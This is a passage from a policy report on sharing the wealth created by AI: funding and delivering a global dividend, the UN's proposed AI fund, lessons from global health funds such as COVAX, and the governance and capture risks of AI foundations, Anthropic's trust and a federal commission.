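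Yelizarova, a founding researcher there, developed the idea into a global dividend, a regular payment that people would receive as a right. But she doubts that the Windfall Clause could fund it, because companies can keep their profits below the threshold by hiding, moving or reinvesting them. She considers three other sources. The fund could own shares in AI companies and their suppliers, governments could pass on some of their tax revenue, or AI developers could require any customer that replaces much of its workforce to pay into the fund. The last is the least promising, because a developer that didn't impose the charge would win customers from those that did.

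The organisation now called Windfall Trust advises governments instead. Its chief executive, Adrian Brown, spent two decades working on government and technology, according to CSIS. The organisation most likely changed its role because there is no windfall to distribute yet, whereas governments can use advice now. The new role also fits Yelizarova's point that public pensions and the International Monetary Fund came out of crises, and that it helps to have a plan ready when one arrives.

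A drawback of the change is that governments answer to their own voters, so an organisation that advises them will tend to work on national schemes. A company that signed the Windfall Clause today would still need to find someone to receive the money and distribute it worldwide.

### $49 for everyone or $488 for the poorest

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example for 2060, the clause would raise $488 billion (in 2010 dollars). Shared equally among ten billion people, that is only about $49 each for the year. If it all went to the poorest billion, each would get about $488, or $1.34 a day.

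An American would hardly notice an extra $49 a year. About one person in ten now lives on less than $3 a day, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. If the same money went only to that tenth, each person would get about $1.34 a day, which would raise the income of someone living on $2 a day by about two-thirds. Starting with the poorest is therefore the better use of a sum this size. The case for paying everyone is political, since people may defend a fund more firmly if it pays them too, but $49 is probably too little to have that effect.

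A payment this large, relative to local incomes, could push up prices. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) tested this in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor rural households. Prices rose by only about 0.1% on average, and neighbours who received nothing were also better off because recipients spent money locally. The result might not hold in a remote area with few traders, or if a whole country received the money at once.

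### Paying people without papers or bank accounts

A global dividend needs a list of recipients and a way to pay them. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity and that 1.3 billion adults have no account with a bank or a mobile money service.

The fund would first have to register people and make sure that nobody registered twice. Togo did this quickly during the pandemic in 2020. People applied by typing a code into a basic phone and entering their voter card number, and those who qualified received money on the phone. For a later round, the government had no reliable record of who was poor, so researchers estimated poverty from satellite pictures and patterns of phone use. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) found that this method missed fewer poor people than choosing recipients by district or other simple rules. It missed more than a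 complete national register would have, but Togo didn't have one.

People without voter cards or phones need another way to register and collect payments. Local officials or neighbours can vouch for someone who has no papers, and the fund can record a fingerprint or iris scan to stop them from registering again elsewhere. In Jordan, the UN refugee agency has let Syrian refugees withdraw cash by looking into an iris scanner at a bank machine, without a card or account of their own. In Pakistan, millions of families collected emergency payments in 2020 after a fingerprint check at a bank machine or shop.

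Strict identity checks can also deny benefits to people who are entitled to them, as two Indian trials by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar show. In Andhra Pradesh, the state introduced biometric cards for welfare payments but still paid people who didn't have one. Officials stole less and recipients got their money sooner. Jharkhand was stricter and required people to link their food rations to a biometric number. Corruption fell there too, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some point. A global fund should therefore accept some fraud and give people a local office where they can complain when a scanner fails.

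Small payments are expensive to deliver for their size. If registering and paying one person costs $5 a year, that is 10% of a $49 dividend but only 1% of a $488 one. A government could also refuse to let the fund operate or demand that the money pass through its own budget. Paying people directly avoids corrupt officials but lets outsiders decide how a large part of a country's income is distributed. This problem has no neat answer, but a fund could publish what it sends to each district so that residents can check whether it arrives.

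### Money, access or technology

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares three things that countries could share: cash, access to AI systems, and the resources for building them, such as chips, data and trained engineers.

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, since people can spend it on AI or anything else. The simplest way for a rich country to share it would be to tax AI profits and increase its foreign aid. But the record of aid is discouraging. Only five of 31 donor countries met the UN's target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, as Dennis and colleagues note, and International Health Policies' *IHP News 898* (2026) reports that aid fell by a record 23% in 2025. Alternatively, a group of governments could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people abroad. Such a fund would insure those people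 against lost wages in the same way that Korinek and Lockwood say a national fund would.

Access to AI is cheaper to provide. In early 2025, a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average yearly income in the poorest countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, although customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the discount. Falling prices will solve much of this problem without any programme, and Dennis and colleagues accept that some benefit sharing may prove redundant. But lower prices don't help the roughly one-third of the world's people who are offline. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people used the internet in 2023.

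Sharing technology would give a country the most independence, because the country could build AI for its own languages and needs, but it is also the hardest to do well. A shipment of advanced chips is of little use to a country without engineers or reliable power, and many engineers leave for better pay abroad. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India had stayed there. Chips and open models also carry a greater risk of misuse than cash does.

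The United States restricts exports of advanced chips for security reasons, but it may still share some AI for its own benefit, to win customers away from China or to persuade other countries to accept safety rules. Such a bargain is more likely to succeed than an appeal to generosity, but it leaves the weaker country exposed to pressure. If that country's hospitals rely on a donated American system, the United States can threaten to switch it off during an unrelated trade dispute. The threat is weaker if the hospitals use a public model that they can run themselves.

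### The UN's proposed AI fund

The United Nations has proposed a Global Fund for AI that would mostly share technology. A UN advisory body recommended the fund in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide", and the UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) set out a design. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly from governments and foundations. It would help the countries with the least AI capacity acquire some computing power, data and trained staff, and write a national plan. Donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipients would sit on its steering committee, and independent experts would assess each project.

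If 40 countries split $3 billion equally over three years, each would get $25 million a year, about the cost of training Apertus, the Swiss public model, at the illustrative chip price used earlier. That could pay for a small computing centre and a training programme, which would be a gain for a country that has neither. It would not replace anyone's wages, so the UN fund and a global dividend address different problems.

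All the contributions would be voluntary. One suggestion is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At 0.03%, raising $3 billion would take $10 trillion of transactions. The UN report compares this to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but governments require passengers to pay that charge, while a platform could stop donating at any time.

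Progress has been slow. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for the fund, a sum he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News, 2026). In July he promised to present recommendations soon (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). The fund was still a proposal at the time of a summit in Barbados on 23 November (allAfrica, 2026), and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

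His successor will face American resistance. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that international talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A fund that only pays for training and equipment is quite different from global governance, and other donors could start it without the United States. But the fund would then exclude the country with the most AI companies to tax or persuade to contribute.

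### Four funds for global health

Global health has the longest record of sharing expensive technology between countries. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for treatment and prevention, Gavi buys vaccines for children, and Unitaid helps bring new treatments to poorer countries at lower prices. COVAX bought Covid-19 vaccines from 2020 to 2023.

| Fund | Source of money | Board seats | How it divides the help | Results |
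|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | Mostly donor governments, which make new pledges every three years | Ten votes for donors and ten for recipient governments, charities and affected communities | By disease burden and national income | 72 million lives saved since 2002, by its own estimate |
| Gavi | Governments, the Gates Foundation and bonds | Donor and recipient governments, UN agencies, vaccine makers, charities and independent members | To countries below an income limit, which pay more as they grow richer | Over a billion children vaccinated |
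| Unitaid | Airline ticket taxes, governments and foundations | Founding governments, African and Asian countries, charities, foundations and the World Health Organization | By project, with no fixed amount for each country | A 2020 deal that cut the price of a children's HIV treatment by about three-quarters |
| COVAX | Donors, for 92 poorer economies; richer ones paid for themselves | None of its own; Gavi's board oversaw the purchasing | Doses for the same percentage of each population, up to 20% at first | Nearly two billion doses, many of them late |

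The Global Fund gives recipients the most formal power. A decision needs two-thirds of the donor votes and two-thirds of the remaining votes, so neither side can outvote the other. But the board can only divide what donors choose to give, and in October 2026 the fund was $5.36 billion short (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*).

Unitaid's ticket taxes don't depend on a new pledge every three years, but the $2.5 billion they have raised since 2006 is only around $130 million a year, while the Global Fund has paid out an average of almost $3 billion a year. Gavi made its income more reliable by having some governments sign legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years. Investors bought bonds backed by those promises, which gave Gavi the money immediately. According to the UN report, this nearly doubled its funding in its first five years. Bonds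 don't create extra money, since the governments must repay investors with interest, but they suit a problem that is cheaper to solve early.

*Global Fund Report Shows Countries Fought to Protect Essential Health Services* (The Global Fund, 2026) gives a figure of 72 million lives saved. This estimate covers everything that prevented deaths from the three diseases in the countries where the fund works, including treatment that those countries and other donors paid for. The true cost per life saved is therefore higher than the roughly $900 found by dividing the $65 billion the fund had paid out by mid-2025 by 72 million. Still, the fund could be far less effective than the $900 figure suggests and remain one of the better uses of public money.

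### What COVAX could not buy

COVAX tested whether a fund can secure a scarce good that rich countries also want. It planned to deliver two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021, and to give every participating country enough for a fifth of its people before any received more. Sharing by population was a sound principle. *IHP News 898* cites a model of a severe flu pandemic in which dividing vaccines by population instead of purchasing power saves 2.7 million more lives.

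Rich countries ordered Covid-19 vaccines first. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer nearly $2 billion for its first 100 million doses. By mid-November, countries with 14% of the world's population had reserved about half of all the doses that manufacturers had promised, according to research by So and Woo in the *BMJ*. COVAX was still raising money, and had about $2.4 billion for poorer countries by the end of the year. Many of its orders were behind others in the queue.

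COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back vaccine exports for most of the year. COVAX had contracts and had paid for doses, but it couldn't make a government allow their export. It delivered a little over 900 million doses by the end of 2021, less than half its target. By then, fewer than one person in ten in the poorest countries had received a first dose, compared with about three-quarters of people in rich ones.

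COVAX still supplied about three-quarters of the Covid-19 vaccines that the poorest countries received, and many of them would have waited even longer without it. But during the shortage, its fair formula could only divide the doses that richer countries had left. The fund worked well as a buyer once the shortage was over, and by 2022 it could get more doses than countries were able to use.

AI models are easier to copy than vaccines, but they run on scarce chips that few countries make. A $3 billion UN fund would have to compete for chips with companies that spend several times as much every quarter, and an exporting government could block delivery, as India did with vaccines. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed shared pools of chips in each region, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In a shortage, chips already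 installed in Nairobi would be more reliable than a promise of computing time in Virginia, although their owners would have to replace them every few years.

Countries could also agree on how to share a scarce resource before a shortage begins. The pandemic treaty adopted in 2025 aims to have manufacturers set aside 20% of their vaccines and medicines for the World Health Organization in an emergency and donate at least half of that. The details have been difficult to negotiate, and a ninth round of talks opened in Geneva in November 2026, according to International Health Policies' *IHP news 905* (2026). For a similar reserve of computing power, the governments that control the chips would have to agree, and they have the most to lose by doing so.

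## Who appoints, supervises and removes the people in charge

Every institution that shares out AI wealth leaves large decisions to a small group of people. The OpenAI Foundation has eleven directors, the Sanders bill would create seven commissioners, and twenty members vote on the Global Fund's board. Outsiders can control each group in different ways:

| | American foundation | Commission in the Sanders bill | Global Fund |
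|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | Usually the existing board | The president and Senate, from lists that congressional leaders supply | Governments, charities and affected communities, each for their own seats |
| What must they serve? | The charity's stated purpose | Goals in a statute, which Congress can change | The fund's charter |
| Who can inspect the records? | The state attorney general and the tax authority | Congress and its auditors | An inspector general who reports to the board |
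| Who can sue? | The attorney general and board members, but rarely beneficiaries | Companies it harms, but usually not taxpayers | Almost nobody, because of legal immunity |
| Who can remove members? | The board or a court | The president | Whoever chose them |

The people who are supposed to benefit can hardly ever sue, whichever form the institution takes.

### Who can take a charity to court

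When managers waste a company's money, shareholders lose and can sue. A charity has no shareholders, so American law makes each state's attorney general responsible for protecting charities' money. Attorneys general can demand a charity's records and negotiate changes with its board. If that fails, they can ask a judge to block a sale, make trustees repay money or remove trustees. The federal tax authority can also withdraw a charity's tax exemption, but that mostly hurts the charity itself.

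Courts generally don't let potential beneficiaries sue a charity, because judges worry that charities would spend their money on lawyers if every disappointed applicant could sue. They make an exception for small, clearly defined groups. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), a court in Washington, D.C., let elderly women who might have lived in a free home for poor widows challenge its closure. The exception might also cover a charity for the former dockworkers of one port, but almost certainly not a charity for all of humanity, so a wider purpose leaves fewer people able to enforce it.

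State attorneys general have few staff to supervise charities. In 2016, researchers at Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute counted about 355 full-time employees doing this work across all the state offices, or roughly one for every 3,000 charities. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, which makes the office accountable, but only to people in that state. The two who supervise the OpenAI Foundation answer to the voters of Delaware and California, where about 0.5% of the world's population lives.

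English law lets people with an interest in a charity sue if they get permission from a judge or the Charity Commission, a national regulator. For a local charity, any two residents of the area can seek that permission. An American state could adopt this rule for very large AI charities without exposing every small charity to lawsuits.

### The Hershey Trust

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded a boarding school for orphan boys in Pennsylvania in 1909. The school is free and now takes girls and boys from poor families. Hershey later gave the school's trust his shares in the Hershey company. The trust still has about 80% of the votes in Hershey, although it owns less than a third of the shares. The same people have run both the school and the separate company that manages the trust, and they choose their own successors.

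The trust's wealth outgrew the school, reaching about $17 billion by 2021 for roughly 2,000 pupils, or more than $8 million each. The rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets each year would have required spending about $425,000 per pupil, but it doesn't apply to the trust because tax law treats a school as a public charity.

In 2002, with more than half of the trust's money in Hershey shares, the board tried to sell the company. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, of which the trust would have received nearly $4 billion. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs and protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, although the trustees said his office had earlier encouraged them to diversify. In September a judge temporarily blocked the sale because of the harm it might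 do to the community, and the board then voted 10 to 7 to reject the offers. Most of the board soon left, and the legislature passed a law that made such a sale harder.

The pupils had little to gain from keeping the company. In a 2008 study, the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found that, after adjusting for market movements, Hershey's share price rose by more than 25% on news of the sale and fell by nearly 12% when the board cancelled it. They put the cost to the trust at roughly $850 million. The loss looks smaller in hindsight. In 2016 the food company Mondelez offered about 2.4 times what Wrigley had offered per share, adjusted for a stock split, and the American stock market had risen by about as much. But the trust had taken the risk of depending on one company and earned only an ordinary return.

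Later disputes concerned the board's conduct. The school's alumni association sued to restore reforms that the attorney general's office had first negotiated and then relaxed. In 2006 the state's highest court ruled that the association had no right to sue, even though its members had grown up at the school. The office also investigated the trust's purchase of a golf course for $12 million, well above its appraised value, and settled with the board in 2013. In 2016 it accused the board of breaking that settlement. Several long-serving members agreed to leave, and the board accepted ten-year term limits and lower pay. In 2021 board member Robert Heist sued to see the school's financial records.

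The one outsider with real power over the trust acted within weeks when local jobs were at risk, but took years to act on how trustees spent the children's money. An AI charity could meet the same resistance if it tried to sell its shares, because its home state may want to keep the company. When California's attorney general announced the 2025 agreement with OpenAI, the listed concessions included a commitment that the company would stay in California, which benefits the state but does nothing for people elsewhere.

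Letting outsiders choose the trustees does not guarantee better ones. In Hawaii, a princess's will let the state's supreme court justices appoint the five trustees of the Bishop Estate, which supports schools for Native Hawaiian children. The justices chose several powerful politicians, and by the 1990s each trustee was earning up to about $1 million a year. All five lost their positions in 1999, after the federal tax authority threatened to withdraw the estate's tax exemption.

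### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also has power over a company, but it has no money to give away. Its single Class T share pays no dividends but lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund, so the trustees can influence the fund's giving only through the directors they choose and the advice they offer.

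Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in Anthropic. They may not directly hold its stock. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when it announced an appointment in January 2026. This is close to the Hershey method, except that the company is also consulted.

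By late October one of the five seats was empty. Lichtenberg lists the other trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Bernanke and Stubbs had joined since June. All four are experienced, but none made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body.

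Under Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they objected to the release of a model, they could advise against it or replace directors, but they could not stop it themselves.

The seven founders control most other shareholder decisions through a special share, which keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. They also elect the directors the trust does not choose. A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the share. If three favor one option, three favor another and one abstains, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

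How secure the Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust's own power is has been the hardest thing to establish. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who helped design the trust, describes it as a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Only Anthropic and stockholders with a large enough stake had the right to enforce the trust, so the public could not go to court over it. Sufficiently large majorities of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a failsafe for an experimental design.

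The 2024 critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders opposed. In June 2026 Fortune described an academic paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

The October filing answers some of this criticism. The trust's share has no expiry date, but its terms can still change. Employees other than the founders will receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If directors chosen by the trust held back a profitable model, founders who objected could not dismiss them but could ask employees to help overrule the trust. Many employees care about safety and might refuse, but many also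 own ordinary shares, which would be worth more if the model were released.

Anthropic's trust is a stronger check than an ordinary board because the trustees don't profit from the company's success and can replace most of its directors. But every party that can change the trust works for Anthropic or has a financial stake in the company. OpenAI at least has to notify California's attorney general before certain changes of control. Anthropic could add a similar safeguard by requiring an outside body's consent before anyone weakens the trust.

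### Commissioners whom the president can dismiss

Congress has long protected some federal commissioners by letting the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Sanders bill in the U.S. Senate uses the same words for its own commission. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* to strike down this protection for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law. President Trump had dismissed two of its members in 2025 because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

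The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The majority also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected the same commission. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the language was "exceptionally broad".

The ruling leaves open whether it applies to bodies that exercise no executive power, or to the Federal Reserve, which has an unusual history. On the same day, the Court voted 5 to 4 to keep Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continues, according to Ballotpedia.

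Defenders of the Sanders commission could argue that it would act as an investor. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission, it would not write binding rules, investigate companies or sue them. Defenders might also cite the history that the Court uses for the Federal Reserve, which goes back to the First and Second Banks of the United States. The government owned a fifth of the shares in each bank, and presidents did not fully control either.

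But private shareholders owned the rest of those banks and chose most of their directors. The Sanders bill puts its commission inside the Treasury and requires it to use company board seats to pursue goals set by Congress. The Supreme Court treats carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties as executive power, so the commissioners' protection from removal would probably fail.

The rest of the fund would probably survive, because the Court usually removes an invalid dismissal clause and leaves the remainder of a law in place. The president would then have great influence over half the votes in every large American AI company. If the commission told its directors to delay a model that the president wanted the army to use, the president could dismiss the commissioners who had supported the delay. The replacements would still need the Senate's consent, but the remaining commissioners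 would know that they too could be dismissed for such a vote.

The democratic argument for this result is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. The Court also says that the public knows whom to blame when one person is responsible. This argument is weaker for a fund meant to last for generations. In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Gibson Dunn expects policy at formerly independent agencies to change more from one president to the next. With a shareholding this large, those changes would also affect how private companies are run.

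Congress could reduce the danger by giving the fund no votes. The law that governs the Thrift Savings Plan, a retirement scheme for federal employees, bars government officials from voting its shares. Alternatively, Congress could put the shares in a trust outside the government, as it did in 2001 with the National Railroad Retirement Investment Trust, which invests pension money for railway workers. Railway unions choose three trustees, railway companies choose three, and those six choose a seventh, so the president appoints none of them.

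The ruling concerns only the American president's power over federal officials, so state funds and foreign ones can keep their own safeguards. In Norway, parliament sets the broad rules, the finance ministry issues detailed instructions and the central bank invests the money. Parliament also appoints a supervisory council to check the bank. A politician who wanted to misuse the fund would need cooperation from several of these bodies.

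### International funds and legal immunity

Many international bodies have legal immunity. This stops a hostile government from seizing their money through its courts, but it can also stop people they harm from suing. In 2015, fishermen and farmers from Gujarat in India sued the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to companies, over damage from a coal power station it helped fund. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the corporation's immunity was not absolute, but lower courts then dismissed the case because it was mainly about events in India.

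The Global Fund relies more on its inspector general, who investigates fraud and publishes the results. In January 2011, press reports about these investigations led Germany and Sweden to withhold money, and the fund later tightened its controls. The known losses were small compared with its spending, and the fund had found them itself. Its board dismissed the inspector general in 2012, saying his work was unsatisfactory. Whether or not that decision was justified, an inspector whom the board can dismiss has a reason to be careful about embarrassing it.

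The episode also shows that a donor government can pressure the fund without a board vote by withholding a payment, which gives it leverage that patients who go without medicine lack.

### Ways to give the public a voice

The public could elect trustees directly. Members of CalPERS, which manages pensions for California's public employees, elect six of its 13 board members. This works for people who share an employer and know what they are owed. A national fund would need much larger elections, and many people might not vote. If 5% of America's roughly 260 million adults voted, a candidate would need about 6.5 million votes to win a two-way contest. Only candidates with money or a large organisation behind them could reach that many people, and AI companies have plenty of money to back candidates.

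A board can reserve seats for particular groups instead of holding a general election. On the Global Fund's board, people living with HIV, tuberculosis and malaria share a seat. Such representatives can bring knowledge that officials lack, but somebody must decide which groups get seats. Unions could speak for workers who still have jobs, but workers whom AI had already replaced might have no organisation to nominate anyone.

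A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let one decide how to give away €25 million, and she had no veto. The organisers invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents, then selected 50 people who, as a group, roughly resembled the population. They met over six weekends, heard from experts and divided the money among 77 organisations.

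Members of an assembly don't need to raise campaign money or please a party. But the organisers choose the experts and the question, and a group that disbands after six weekends can't supervise anybody. An assembly would suit a large choice that comes up every few years, such as how much of an AI fund to spend on health care and how much on cash payments. A permanent board could carry out the assembly's decision, and would have to explain any departure from it in writing.

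Consultation is the easiest method to organise and gives the public the least power. In April 2025, while trying to restructure, OpenAI created a Nonprofit Commission to advise it on the future of its charity. OpenAI chose the members. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors, led the group, which included the labour leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment. The commission heard from more than 500 people and organisations and reported in July.

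The commission considered OpenAI's technology too important for a corporation alone to govern. It asked OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, give it substantial money quickly, and let communities take part in its decisions. OpenAI announced its $50 million fund for community groups almost immediately. The nonprofit also kept formal control, but the commission deserves little credit for that because OpenAI had already promised it in May.

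The request for public participation has had the least effect. The public had no vote on any of the three directors who joined the Foundation's board in 2026. OpenAI had good reason to listen in the summer of 2025, when the attorneys general could still have blocked its restructuring. A commission with a permanent right to nominate two directors would have kept some influence after the restructuring closed.

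### Independence and the risk of capture

An institution is captured when it comes to serve a narrow group instead of its purpose. Making a board independent of one group often exposes it more to another, so the right safeguard depends on which group is most likely to capture it.

For a foundation, the main danger is its own insiders, including managers of the company that supplied its wealth. OpenAI's overlapping boards show that this danger can arise without anyone breaking a rule. A foundation needs fixed terms for its directors, some directors appointed by outsiders, and a right to sue that doesn't depend entirely on one elected official. Several outside bodies should make the appointments, because a single body can hand out seats as favours, as Hawaii's justices did.

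A state fund is most vulnerable to the politicians in office. They may use its shareholder votes to reward friendly companies, or spend too much of its money before an election. Alaska's yearly argument over its fund's dividend is a mild example. Since *Slaughter*, long terms do less to protect federal board members from political pressure. A federal fund would therefore be safer with fixed payout rules and no shareholder votes, although giving up the votes would reduce the public's influence.

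Large donors are the most likely to capture an international fund. Binding pledges that last ten or twenty years, like those behind Gavi's bonds, make it harder for one government to demand changes in return for its next payment. They also make it harder for donors to react to fraud, unless the contract lets an independent auditor suspend payments.

In a company with a supervising trust, such as Anthropic, founders, employees and investors can capture the trust if they are able to rewrite its terms or influence the choice of trustees. The company may have a good reason to change a new and untested structure, but it could publish any proposed change six months in advance to give the trustees, the press and regulators time to object.

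All four kinds of institution need an inspector whom the board cannot dismiss or defund. A large fund can easily afford this. An inspection office costing $50 million a year would use about 0.02% of the OpenAI Foundation's estimated $260 billion each year.
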